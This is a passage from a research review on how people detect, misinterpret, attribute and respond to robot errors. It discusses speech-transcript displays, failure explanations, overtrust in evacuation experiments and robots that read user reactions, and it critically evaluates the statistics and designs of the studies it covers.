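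The difference is striking, but part of it is true by definition, because people without a transcript couldn't use one. The numbers also don't include how many mishearings there were in either group or how many people noticed from the reply alone, so nine encounters out of 54 is not a detection rate.

### When a harmless slip becomes a problem

A transcript shows every recognition error, including those that don't affect what the robot does. Suppose the owner says "top drawer, please" and the tablet shows "top drawer, peas". The robot will still go to the right drawer, but the owner may stop to correct it. An experiment on error detection counts this correction as a hit rather than a false alarm, because the transcript is wrong, even though the correction wastes the owner's time and prevents nothing.

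Rudaz and Licoppe worry about this mainly for leisurely conversation, which relies on people letting small mismatches pass. They cite a pilot study by Mellmann and colleagues (2024) in which people rated Pepper's communication skills higher when its tablet didn't show its perceptions, goals and actions, although several other results favoured the display. The balance is different for a robot that puts things away. If it mishears an instruction and replies "Of course", the conversation goes smoothly, but the owner has to deal with the error later, when the scissors aren't where they should be.

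Correcting the robot can cause further trouble. Pepper's chatbot could not connect the word "mel" with what its tablet had just displayed. Newer systems have related problems. *Mm, Wat?* (2025) reports that conversational agents struggle to recognise when a user signals trouble with something the agent said. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) compared the museum recordings with people using ChatGPT's voice mode in 2025, and found that in both settings people had to manage the risk that anything they said would set off another reply. Two people discussing a transcript in front of a robot run the same risk.

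As one remedy, Rudaz and Licoppe suggest displaying a transcript only when the recogniser has low confidence in it, or only after information such as names, dates and schedules. The second idea makes sense because people often acknowledge such information with a word or two, which doesn't reveal what they heard, so in human conversation they sometimes repeat it back. "The top drawer" is information of this kind, and a robot that showed or repeated it would let the owner check what it had heard.

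Relying on the recogniser's confidence is riskier because it catches only the errors that the recogniser marks as uncertain. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a system that asks about an uncertain stretch of speech instead of displaying everything. In one failed example from the paper, the system asked what the speaker had said between "Yeah" and "the like". The speaker had never said "the like", and the system then misrecognised the answer as well. Further on, it also left "doesn't it" transcribed as "isn't" without asking.

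### What a handful of episodes can establish

An experimenter could fairly object that Rudaz and Licoppe chose their episodes because they were especially clear. Two or three such cases can't show how often people notice a mishearing, or whether a transcript raises that rate on average. Other methods can measure such rates. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) cites an experiment by Hong and Findlater (2018) in which people missed about half of the recognition errors when a synthetic voice read the text back at 200 words a minute.

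Conversation analysts reply that counting too early hides what is being counted. If a visitor says nothing after a wrong reply, they may have missed the error, or noticed it and decided it didn't matter. Rudaz and Licoppe cite Schegloff's warning that a count can lump together actions that the people involved treated as different. Rudaz and colleagues add that experiments on how machines take turns in conversation tend to treat the interaction as a black box. In his thesis, *How Do Robots Become “Social Robots”?* (2024), Rudaz argues that explanations of what went wrong should use the features that participants themselves treated as relevant.

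The "look up" episode shows why single cases are worth studying closely. The woman accepted the refusal, heard about the transcript and then repeated her request with the stress on the misheard word. That sequence is hard to explain without the transcript, and an average detection rate would not have revealed that somebody else told her about it. One clear case is enough to show that information can reach a user this way.

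Rudaz and Licoppe hold that an action becomes an error only when people treat it as one. Taken strictly, this view means that nobody could miss an error, so it would make no sense to ask whether transparency helps users miss fewer. But they also describe the handshake episode as starting with a speech recognition error "from a purely technical point of view". It seems better to describe both what the recogniser got wrong and what people treated as wrong, and ask how often the two coincide.

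The Paris experiment was well suited to this because Pepper's recogniser produced text in both groups, whether or not the tablet displayed it. If that text still exists, researchers could compare it with the recordings to count the mishearings in each group and how many of them people tried to repair. They would also need to count objections to correctly recognised requests. These counts would still miss people who noticed an error but didn't tell the robot, like some of the museum visitors in Vienna.

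## How people misread robot actions when explanations are missing or poor

People can mistake a robot's error for success, or its correct behaviour for an error. They can also notice that something is wrong but blame the wrong party, sometimes themselves. The four views differ on whether these misreadings come from hidden beliefs and plans, a poor understanding of how the robot works, reassuring explanations, or other people's remarks.

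Examples of people misreading a silent robot don't show that the missing explanation caused the mistake, because the same people might also have misread a robot that explained itself. Testing this requires an experiment that varies the explanation, and some of the most striking examples come from studies that didn't.

### A thermos in the bin

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. The robot never explained its actions. Each person started with $10 and, before each of three videos, bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss. The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or a failure followed by a success, and the other two always showed successes.

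In one failure, the arm dropped a reusable thermos in the bin and left the plastic bottle on the table. Of the 26 people who saw this, 42% (about 11) said the robot had successfully moved the plastic bottle. After this result, Violette and colleagues added two more failures, in which the arm put a stapler in the bin or a marker pen in a mug. Across all videos except the thermos failure, only about 8 of 300 people disagreed with the researchers about whether the robot had succeeded.

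People therefore had little trouble recognising most of the failures. The 11 may have misunderstood the task and judged the robot correctly by the wrong standard. They had seen an unlabelled photograph of the table, and anyone who, like the robot, mistook the thermos for the water bottle would have seen it do what they expected and missed the error.

The results from the bets were different. Violette and colleagues combined each bet with the person's confidence in it to get a perceived reliability score, from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the score changed after the first video.

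| What the robot did | Average change in perceived reliability |
|---|---|
| Failed to grasp the bottle | −3.40 |
| Froze before grasping it | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a thermos in the bin | +0.19 |
| Put the bottle in the bin | +1.31 |

These averages are rough, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.9 points. The differences among the five failures were not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.068), and Violette and colleagues call this weak evidence.

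They offer three possible reasons why people penalized the robot so little for some mistakes. A thermos is more like a bottle than a stapler is, because thermoses and bottles both hold drinks. People may also care less about the wrong object than about the wrong destination. Or they may divide the task into picking and placing, and give the robot partial credit for getting something into the bin. Only the similarity between the thermos and the bottle would also explain why people mistook the thermos error for a success.

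People can notice an error without holding it against the robot, as they did with the stapler. Nearly everyone knew that the robot had failed, but only 3 of 30 gave the failure as a reason for their next bet, compared with 14 of 30 after the failed grasp. One person wrote that the robot had moved the stapler successfully, so they believed in its abilities but weren't sure that it would pick up the right item. That is a sensible reading of the video, so a steady reliability score isn't a sign that people missed the error. People who had bet on the robot also lost $2 when it binned the thermos, so they could have learned from the payout that it had failed.

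People also often misread the kind of failure. When Violette and colleagues asked whether the robot had difficulty physically moving the bottle, 29% gave an answer that didn't fit their video. Most of them had seen the robot freeze or choose the wrong object but reported physical difficulty. The question may have encouraged this, because a robot that never touches the bottle has in some sense had difficulty moving it. Still, an owner who blames a weak gripper when the robot has confused two objects will look for the wrong fix.

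Some people thought that the robot with the marker was disobeying. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) reports a similar reaction to a robot that explained very little. People watched a Baxter robot fail to hand over a cup, without knowing that the cup was slightly out of reach. In some versions, the robot shook its head to hint that it couldn't reach the cup. When it did this without moving its arm, people wanted to know why it had disobeyed. A head shake can mean "I can't" or "I won't", and the robot hadn't visibly tried to reach the cup.

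An explanation might have helped the people who saw the thermos, depending on its wording. If the robot had mistaken the thermos for the bottle, it could announce "I am putting the bottle in the bin", which would accurately report its false belief and confirm the viewer's misreading. A photograph of the chosen object beside the instruction would give the viewer a better chance of noticing the error, although nobody has compared the two.

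### Correct behaviour that looks like a fault

Some researchers count any behaviour that clashes with people's expectations as an error. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) defines errors as departures from the user's mental model of how the robot should behave. *RFM-HRI* (2026) likewise includes failures that people perceive while the hardware and software are working correctly. These definitions help researchers find out what bothers people, but they count a correct action as an error whenever a user mistakes it for one.

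Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, describe some likely false alarms outside the laboratory. For about three weeks, their robot arm made coffee in a university hallway with no researcher watching. They recorded 39 interactions with 49 people, during which the robot made 43 errors. Some errors were staged, such as forgetting the cup, and others were genuine. The robot didn't talk or explain what it was doing.

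Some customers also objected to the robot gripping the cup tightly, taking two cups instead of one, and pulling hard on the capsule dispenser, none of which the researchers considered errors. The first two were deliberate, because a tight grip was more reliable and a second cup kept the drink from being too hot to hold. The paper doesn't give a reason for the hard pull. Another customer distrusted the robot because it picked up the capsule before the cup, although it was programmed to work in that order.

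A one-sentence explanation about hot drinks would probably have cleared up customers' confusion about the second cup. The system included a language-model component for conversation, but the researchers left it off because they wanted to study a robot that wasn't social. The study therefore couldn't compare a robot that explained its actions with one that didn't. Stiber and colleagues also don't report how many customers misread each behaviour, so the study shows that such misreadings happen but not how often.

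People's visible reactions don't reliably show whether they noticed an error. People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors, but they also often reacted to correct behaviour. They smiled during 60% of the errors, and outside the errors they smiled in 62% of the interactions. A smile after the robot drops a capsule may mean that the customer noticed the mistake, or only that they enjoy watching the robot.

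*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) proposes a way to decide which robot actions need explaining. It applies to robots whose software keeps separate records of what they believe, what they want and what they have committed to doing. For each action, the robot stores a set of actions the user would expect next. Before taking an action outside that set, it explains the action and adds it to the set, assuming the user has now learned to expect it. For example, a robot that drives to the dishwasher before fetching a used cup would explain that the dishwasher door is closed and that it intends to open the door.

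This could work well in a home with one owner. The coffee robot would need a separate set for each customer, or only the first would hear about the second cup. The method also addresses false alarms more than misses. A robot that mistakes a thermos for a bottle would not classify binning it as surprising, so it would not mention it.

### A detour with and without a reason

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of whether an explanation changes how people judge unexpected behaviour. On a computer, 82 people followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission to collect supplies. In a practice run, the robot kept to the planned route and crossed a river by a bridge. In the main mission, it left the route to take a shortcut because the river had apparently dried up. People couldn't see the river when the robot turned.

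The robot said nothing to half of the participants. It gave the other half regular updates, and at the turn it told them it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. After the turn, trust in the silent robot fell while trust in the talking robot held steady, leaving a gap of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale (p < 0.001). The talking robot had also given updates in the practice run, where trust did not differ significantly between the groups. This makes it more likely that the reason for the detour mattered, and not just the progress updates themselves.

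Kox and colleagues then told half of each group that the riverbed had been dry and the team had arrived two minutes early. They told the others that the riverbed hadn't fully dried, quicksand had blocked the crossing and the mission had failed. News of the failure lowered trust, but people still trusted the robot more if it had explained itself, by an average of 0.8 points across both outcomes. The benefit of the explanation did not differ significantly between outcomes (p = 0.445).

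The missing explanation did make people judge the robot more harshly for what might have been a good decision, but the same explanation protected trust just as well when the shortcut was a bad idea. Nobody could have told the two cases apart at the turn, because the robot gave the same reason in both and the river was out of sight. A live picture of the riverbed might have let people do so. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show whether people thought the unexplained detour was an error or merely wanted to know more.

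### Suspecting a hidden motive

People may also suspect a robot's purpose when it works as intended. Lebrun and colleagues use the term "phantom costs" for the hidden motives and risks that people imagine behind an overly generous offer. In their cookie experiment, having leftovers explains why someone would offer a stranger a cookie, but not why they would pay the stranger two dollars to eat it. Lebrun and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether an explanation is sufficient for the offer and whether it is plausible coming from that speaker.

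The less plausible people found an explanation, the worse the intentions they attributed to the person or robot giving it (p < 0.001). The paper reports that this link was stronger for the robot, but the signs of its coefficients seem to imply that it was weaker. The coefficient was −0.75 for plausibility and +0.47 for the additional effect of plausibility when the speaker was a robot. It is safer to conclude only that implausible explanations and suspicion went together for both.

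The suspicious people may not have been misreading anything, because the story includes no reason for the robot's offer of money. Everyone also heard the same account of the leftovers. A better test would keep the offer the same and have the robot give different reasons for it, such as a shop wanting opinions on a new recipe.

### Who gets the blame when a robot contradicts its user

Sometimes people notice a conflict but have to work out who caused it. In *Who Should I Believe?*, 176 people watched a video from the viewpoint of somebody who remembers taking their medicine at 5 pm. A talking robot, Furhat, tells this person that the time is 4 pm. Half the participants saw a robot that only stated the time, while the other half saw one that gave details from its records when challenged, and mentioned an iPad and a family sharing account. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was.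 Afterwards, participants imagined themselves as the user and gave the most likely cause of the conflict.

| Most likely cause | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for example by misremembering | 50.0% | 21.6% |
| Somebody else had changed the information | 4.5% | 35.2% |
| The robot | 20.5% | 19.3% |
| A clock change | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| Something else, or several causes | 12.5% | 18.2% |

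The paper reports no statistical test of these differences, but with 88 people in each column, the first two are much too large to be due to chance. Without an explanation, half the participants blamed the user whose part they were playing. With an explanation, many fewer did, but they were no more likely to suspect the robot. Instead, more of them blamed partners, children and other people who might have changed the schedule.

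Participants most likely thought of the family because the explanation mentioned a family account. This would be useful if somebody really had changed the schedule, and the researchers are right to worry about relatives who do so carelessly or maliciously. But if a software fault had moved the medicine to 4 pm, the same explanation could start an argument at home and leave the fault in place. The researchers suggest that well-chosen transparency can help users detect and correctly interpret robot errors. Their experiment can't show this, because the scenario doesn't establish whether the robot, the user or somebody else was wrong.

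Participants also chose when to take the medicine. Of the 166 who picked one of the two times, 113 (68%) followed the robot. The figure was 63% with the explanation and 73% without it, but the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that people tended to overtrust the robot.

People's choices varied with what they believed about the cause. The robot's time was chosen by 87% of those who blamed the user, 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who thought somebody else had changed the information. If these percentages had been the same with and without the explanation, the shift in blame alone would have reduced the number of people choosing the robot's time by about 13. The actual reduction was 9. The explanation may therefore have affected decisions about as much as expected, but the experiment was too small to confirm this. People also chose a time before they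 gave their reasons, so some may have picked a cause that justified their choice.

It is also hard to tell whether people overtrusted the robot. Following its stored schedule is overtrust only if the robot deserved less reliance than it got, and a stored schedule can be better evidence than a person's memory. The 16 people who blamed the robot and still followed it seem to be the clearest cases, but "robot-related reasons" included updated settings, and a robot with updated settings could be right.

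Although the experiment varied transparency, ratings on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the versions, even on its "transparent" scale. In the shortened version used by Lebrun and colleagues, participants use this scale to rate whether the robot is genuine and sincere, and a robot can seem equally sincere whether or not it shows its records.

### Apologising for a robot's mistake

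People also blame themselves when they are taking part in an interaction rather than just imagining it. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, 42 people gave instructions to a "trainee robot", which was an actor in mirrored sunglasses. For 26 of them, the actor deliberately got 6 of the 12 garments wrong, for example by dropping them in the wrong basket, and gave no explanation. Some participants apologised, and some thought their own instructions had caused the error.

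Participants said "sorry" 31 times while dealing with garments that the actor got wrong and 15 times with the others. But they also said "please" 420 times compared with 244, probably because each error required another request, so much of the increase in apologies could come from people talking more. An apology can also be a polite way to ask for something, particularly when the robot is visibly a person. Some people expressed doubts about their own instructions, which is better evidence of self-blame than the number of apologies, but the paper doesn't say how many did.

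The coffee robot shows the opposite mistake. Some customers tried to help it but did the wrong thing without realising it. The robot couldn't detect the help, and it got the blame. An explanation would have to describe the customer's action as well as the robot's, so the robot would need to recognise what people around it are doing.

How a robot is presented can also affect whom people blame. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, review research in which people preferred robots that blamed themselves for mistakes to robots that blamed the user or the team. In another study they describe, people blamed a robot about as much as the surroundings when it was presented as not autonomous, and almost as much as a human partner when it was presented as autonomous. Their review also includes contrary evidence that people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have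 less agency.

The preference for self-blaming robots creates a problem for designers. A robot that always takes the blame would be pleasant to live with and would spare its owner some undeserved guilt. But an owner who had given the wrong instruction would not learn that from the apology, and would probably give the same instruction again.

### When a better explanation leads to a better diagnosis

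An experiment needs failures with known causes to test whether an explanation corrects a misreading. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) used six known causes of failure in a simulated kitchen, where a Fetch robot tried to move objects such as a milk carton from a table to a counter. The 70 participants first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with whichever explanation their group received. They knew that every attempt had failed, and had to identify the cause and choose a solution.

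When an object was hidden, one group heard only that the robot could not find it, and another also heard that this was because the object was hidden from view. Two more groups heard versions of these explanations that added the last step the robot had completed, and a fifth group heard no explanation.

People who heard the reason for a failure improved more at identifying causes than people who heard no explanation (p = 0.0012) or only which action had failed (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing a solution than people who heard no explanation (p = 0.007). This fits the later experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues, in which naming only the failed action led about half the viewers to the wrong cause when the screw bin was empty.

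The fullest explanation, which gave both the reason and the last completed step, also improved diagnosis when the failure left no visible sign in the room. Watching more carefully can't help in those cases, so the robot has to supply the information. However, the explanations came close to giving people the answer. Someone who is told that the object is hidden from view can repeat that as the diagnosis without understanding much about robots.

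In a second experiment with 41 people, Das and colleagues replaced the handwritten explanations with ones from a neural network. They trained ten versions of the network, which produced exactly the right wording 82% of the time on average, and used the best one. With these explanations, people again diagnosed failures better than with none, and not significantly worse than with the handwritten ones. Because this comparison uses average scores, it doesn't show how people did when the network gave the wrong cause, which is when they would be most likely to misread the robot.

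Pramanick and Rossi warn that an incoherent explanation may give people incorrect beliefs. They point out that an explanation can be unintentionally incoherent when a failure and its cause occur at different times. For example, if a robot misses the remote control on the table but fails only when it reaches the television, a picture from the moment of failure won't show the cause.

The published analysis of the experiment by Pramanick and colleagues doesn't test this warning, because it doesn't score what people thought had caused the failure. Participants' written comments might reveal this. The analysis does show that incoherence affected whether people found the explanation sufficient (p < 0.001), but a person can recognise a bad explanation without believing it, or find an explanation convincing and still misunderstand the cause, like the museum visitor with the soldering tin.

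Before getting any explanation, 87% of people recognised that Pepper hadn't completed the task, but only 52% said that something had gone wrong. In one video, a chair blocked the light switch that Pepper was supposed to reach, and a viewer could reasonably blame the chair rather than the robot. Researchers may therefore get very different detection rates from the same people watching the same video, depending on whether they ask "did it finish?" or "did something go wrong?"

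### Which studies varied the explanation

The studies with the thermos, the second coffee cup, the cookie offer and the apologies to Laundrobot show that people misread robots in various ways, but none of them varied the explanation. Only the thermos study gives a usable rate of misreading, and that rate comes from 26 people watching one video. The Baxter study varied the robot's gestures, and people wanted an explanation whichever gestures they saw.

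Four studies varied what the robot explained. Kox and colleagues found an effect on trust, *Who Should I Believe?* found one on blame, and Pramanick and colleagues found one on how people rated the explanation. Of the four, only Das and colleagues compared people's interpretations with a known cause. Better explanations reduced misreading in their experiment and in one by LeMasurier and colleagues, but in both, people already knew about the failures. Poor explanations are therefore a well-supported cause of wrong diagnoses, but only a likely cause of missed errors and false alarms.

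## Whether people who notice an error say so or act on it

An owner can see the robot put the scissors in the second drawer, know that it is wrong, and still leave them there, perhaps because it is late or complaining seems pointless. The four views differ on how much this matters. If errors go uncorrected mainly because the robot's beliefs are hidden, showing those beliefs should fix most of the problem. If explanations reassure people, some owners will see the mistake and do nothing about it. Understanding how the robot works might help an owner know what to say to it, and the conversational view treats speaking up as central.

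Four things usually have to happen before somebody's attention prevents any harm:

1. **Noticing.** The owner realises that something is wrong.
2. **Attributing.** The owner decides that the robot is at fault, and not their own instruction or another person.
3. **Reporting.** The owner tells the robot, or somebody who can fix it.
4. **Intervening.** The owner stops the robot, undoes what it did or refuses to rely on it.

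People can correct an error without reporting it. If an owner moves the scissors without telling the robot, the robot keeps its false record and will probably repeat the mistake.

A display can also help people notice more errors without leading them to correct more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a display raises the share of errors people notice from 60% to 80%, but makes the robot seem so capable that they correct only 60% of the errors they notice, down from 80%. They then correct 48 of every 100 errors with or without the display. Researchers who measured only noticing would consider the display a success, while those who measured only corrections might conclude that people had ignored it.

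### Trust, decisions and what people say they did

In *Transparency in HRI*, Nesset, Robb and colleagues (2021) studied trust and decisions using a robot that triaged patients with suspected Covid-19 as they arrived at a hospital. The effect of the robot's errors on trust depended on how transparent the interaction was. High transparency also led people to make better-informed decisions about their health.

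That is encouraging, because health decisions are much more directly linked to harm than trust ratings. But a better decision doesn't show which step improved. One patient might spot the robot's error and disregard its advice, while another might miss the error but choose well because the explanation contained useful information. The second patient would be at risk if the explanation were wrong too.

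More recent work shows that people can trust a robot whose errors are easy to see. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students take turns with a robotic dog to search for cubes bearing clues to a code. One version of the dog often stopped at cubes with useless symbols or missed useful ones. People still trusted it about as much as a competent version if it followed them around, danced when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. They read the symbols themselves and could hardly have overlooked the useless cubes, so their high trust probably doesn't mean that they missed the errors.

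People's accounts of their own actions aren't a reliable substitute either. In the simulated evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues, 47% of the people who heard one of the four messages said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but according to the movement records, only about 31% ended up in the corridor to its exit. Some may have started following the robot and then changed their minds or lost track of it. In pilot tests, 64% rated the robot's earlier figure of eight as bad guidance, so about a third of people missed or excused an error that was staged to be obvious.

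### Doing what a faulty home robot asks

In an experiment reported in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), a home companion robot behaved either correctly or faultily and made several unusual requests. The faults significantly changed how reliable and trustworthy people thought the robot was, but didn't seem to make much difference to whether people complied with its requests.

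People had to choose whether to do the robot an odd favour, not whether to correct its mistake. A person can consider a robot unreliable and still see no harm in humouring it, especially during an experiment, so their compliance does not show that they noticed the faults and failed to act on them.

Whether a request's effects could be undone significantly affected people's willingness to comply. An owner who ignores scissors in the wrong drawer might well intervene if the robot were about to shred a passport. Experiments on error detection mostly use harmless errors, for good reasons, so they could underestimate how often people intervene when an error is serious.

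### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known experiment on whether people will act against a faulty robot is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led people to a conference room. For half of them, it performed badly on the way. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes it entering the wrong room and circling twice before finding the right one. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When people opened the conference room door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway they had come in by.

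All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it lose its way. That group was small, so the result is compatible with up to a fifth of people refusing to follow it. Even so, the result is very different from earlier simulations, in which people didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes.

By the time the robot pointed to a back exit, its error was over, and nothing obvious suggested that the new instruction was wrong. People therefore weren't quite ignoring an error they had noticed, but they had failed to treat the robot's earlier wandering as a reason to doubt its next instruction. Many also seem not to have considered the alternative. Wagner reports in his slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, that few participants noticed the exit sign and that participants were focused on the robot.

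In a small follow-up, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture in the way, and most of them didn't leave by the safe route they already knew. People questioned the robot's directions when it made an obvious error during the emergency, but some followed it anyway. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) describes participants as following the robot even when they noticed that it was going the wrong way. If so, some people noticed the error and didn't act on it, but there can't have been many of them.

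Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning" (quoted in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, The Christian Science Monitor). Their results give some reason to doubt that indicating a malfunction is enough. In another follow-up, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. Some people still followed it when the alarm went off. They may have assumed that somebody had repaired it, since its lights were on and it was pointing the way. Unannounced errors are even harder to address this way, because the robot has no malfunction to indicate.

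Across all the versions, only 3 of the 42 participants left through the marked exit, according to R&D World. Later work with physical robots has found similar compliance. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a smoke alarm surprised people during an unrelated task with a robot, which then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it, though following a robot to a working exit isn't a failure to act on an error.

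Researchers have suggested that people may defer to a robot because it becomes an authority figure under time pressure, or because they welcome sharing responsibility with it. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) argues that people in emergencies are tense and react to a robot without considering its performance, so results from calm laboratory studies may not carry over. Findings from emergencies may also not apply to calm settings, such as an owner watching a robot tidy at home.

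People who are suspicious of a robot may still go along with it out of politeness or convenience, even when there is no emergency. Wagner's slides describe an experiment by Booth and colleagues (2017) in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. Afterwards, 15 of them said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those had let it in anyway. Judged only by their behavior, those 13 would have seemed to trust the robot.

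Other people fail to intervene because they have stopped checking. Ullrich and colleagues had 110 people imagine that a robot was feeding their cat while they were on safari. Each day they could either take an exciting trip or give it up to check on the cat. The longer the robot worked properly, the less often they checked. In the fourth week the robot failed for three days running, and the cat died if they had taken the trips instead of checking. Recording only whether people stepped in would not separate this group from those who noticed an error and held back, but the two groups would need different remedies.

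### What people did when the laundry went in the wrong basket

The 2025 study *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* shows that people who have the information to notice an error can respond in varied ways. A screen showed participants which basket each garment belonged in, so they could see when Laundrobot, played by an actor, got it wrong.

Many participants corrected Laundrobot and tried to teach it. When it threw a garment at one participant, they laughed and told it, "I'm not a basket, this is a basket". The people who apologised or doubted their own instructions had noticed the problem but weren't sure the robot was at fault. One person asked Laundrobot to pick up an item, watched it fail, and then offered to pick it up themselves. That solved the problem without telling the robot what it had done wrong.

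Laughter was more common after errors, but it is ambiguous. One participant laughed, said "no", took the garment out of the wrong basket and politely asked again. The laugh alone could have meant delight, embarrassment or annoyance, and its meaning became clear only from what the participant did next.

Some people showed no immediate reaction, and the researchers couldn't distinguish their faces or movements from those of people watching a correct action. Yet these participants repeated their instructions more clearly, and one specified the nearest basket on the right and ruled out the far one. An experiment that relied on facial expressions would wrongly count them as missing the error, since their words show that they noticed it. The researchers classed this behaviour as frustration, which fits the people who raised their voices better than those who only added detail.

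Reactions also faded as the errors continued. One participant laughed, smiled and leaned towards Laundrobot at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". The researchers suggest acceptance or resignation as explanations. People who are used to errors may notice them as reliably as before but find them less remarkable.

The study can't show how often people ignore an error they have noticed, because participants had to get every garment into the right basket. An owner at home is freer to decide that correcting an error isn't worth the trouble.

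### A robot that asks whether everything is going to plan

If people often notice errors without reporting them, a robot could look for signs that they have noticed. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built such a system for a robot arm. It works as follows:

1. Cameras track the movements of the user's facial muscles, and a trained model judges from moment to moment whether a change could be a reaction to an error. If more than half of a four-second window looks like one, the system flags a possible error.
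2. A language model does the same for speech. It flags remarks that might be reactions but don't clearly report an error, such as "you missed it".
3. The system ignores the flag unless the robot is moving or has moved within the past three seconds. Otherwise it pauses the arm.
4. The robot asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Is everything going according to plan?"
5. If the user says no, the robot apologises and starts a programmed recovery. If the user says yes, it carries on. After a false alarm from the face model, the system also raises the threshold for a while so that it interrupts less readily.

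Users can report an error in their own words at any time. Knowing whether they do is essential because facial expressions are unreliable evidence that they noticed it, as the coffee robot's smiling customers showed.

Stiber and colleagues compared this proactive system with a reactive one that relied only on users' reports. Fourteen people used each version to build a small bench and to pack items into boxes. The planned errors included a failed grasp, a pipe of the wrong colour and a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies.

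| | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly: average delay before detection | 11.22 s | 8.98 s |
| Assembly: errors detected | 100% | 100% |
| Packing: average delay before detection | 6.74 s | 4.78 s |
| Packing: errors detected | 91.7% | 100% |

The proactive system was about two seconds faster in both tasks, and the differences were significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.048). Users' faces and passing remarks triggered 38.5% of its detections in assembly and 53.8% in packing. The system had learned from reactions during a different assembly job, so its success with packing suggests it can work on new tasks. The difference in errors detected is much less impressive, since, judging from the reported statistics, the reactive version caught 22 of 24 packing errors, two fewer than the proactive version.

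Timing stopped when the system flagged a reaction, before the user had answered the robot's question. This is a fair measure of how soon the arm paused, but the repair began later. The paper also doesn't report how often the robot asked its question when nothing was wrong, although it reports that users didn't mind these interruptions and often liked them.

People who used the proactive system also made their own spoken reports sooner, which Stiber and colleagues attribute to the robot's behaviour. A simpler possibility is that when someone was slow to speak, the robot had more time to ask first, and the error then counted as one the robot had found. The remaining reports would be quicker on average even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

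The interviews provide better evidence that the question helps. One participant hadn't planned to report an error because they doubted the robot could fix it, but they answered no when the robot asked. Another said, "I feel uncomfortable saying that it did something wrong", and was relieved when the robot detected the mistake. Both participants saw the error clearly enough to report it but were reluctant to do so.

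### Errors that nobody reacts to

The system can't pick up an error that the user hasn't noticed, except by luck. If the owner is reading when the scissors go into the second drawer, their face won't show a reaction, so the robot won't ask about it. If they happen to frown at the book, the robot may ask whether everything is going to plan, and they might look up and see the mistake. But they might also say yes without looking, which would make the system less sensitive for a while.

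The 100% detection rates don't contradict this, because the researchers counted only errors that users said they had observed and excluded people who reported none. Errors that users missed therefore couldn't lower the system's score. The figures show that the robot found out about nearly every error its users noticed, but they don't measure how many errors users missed.

The system also responds to users' false alarms. A customer who objected to the coffee robot's second cup would presumably tell a robot with this system that things weren't going to plan, and the robot would apologise for a sensible decision. The system would also have trouble with people whose reactions are invisible or have faded, like some of Laundrobot's users. Stiber and colleagues tested only a single session and acknowledge that reactions may change as people get to know a robot.

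Transparency helps people notice errors, and reading their reactions helps the robot find out that they have, so the two could work well together. Most people using the Mirror Eyes seemed to notice the wrong plate but waited for the arm to confirm it. A robot that detected their surprise could have paused and asked. Nobody has tested this combination, but researchers are working on detecting reactions early enough. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026), a competition to detect robot errors from people's behaviour, includes reactions that come before a failure. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organisers' baseline in at least one part of the competition.

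### Recording private judgements as well as interventions

An experiment on transparency should ask about errors in more than one way. Seven of the museum visitors told Pepper that its report was right but noted an error on the form, so either source alone would have been misleading. It would also help to ask participants separately whether the result is what they wanted and, if not, what went wrong, because someone who blames their own instruction may say no when asked "was that an error?"

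The experiment should also record what people do, including whether they stop the robot, correct it aloud, quietly redo its work or go along with it. In the medication study, some people blamed the robot for the conflict and still followed its schedule. Their stated opinion and their choice would have suggested different levels of trust.

Private questions can change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. A person who has to judge every action will watch more closely than an owner at home, and the robot's question about the plan could have the same effect. One solution is to question some participants after every action and others only at the end, then compare how often the two groups intervene.

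If researchers record both private judgements and interventions, they can calculate sensitivity and the response criterion for each. In the worked example, the revealing display gave a $d'$ of 2.12 and a $c$ of 0.22. If people's private judgements matched those figures but they stopped the robot during only 10 of its 20 errors and 2 of its 80 correct actions, their interventions would give a $d'$ of 1.96 and a $c$ of 0.98. They would distinguish errors from correct actions almost as well when intervening as when judging privately, but would require far more evidence before stepping in. An easy way to object would probably help them more than a clearer display.
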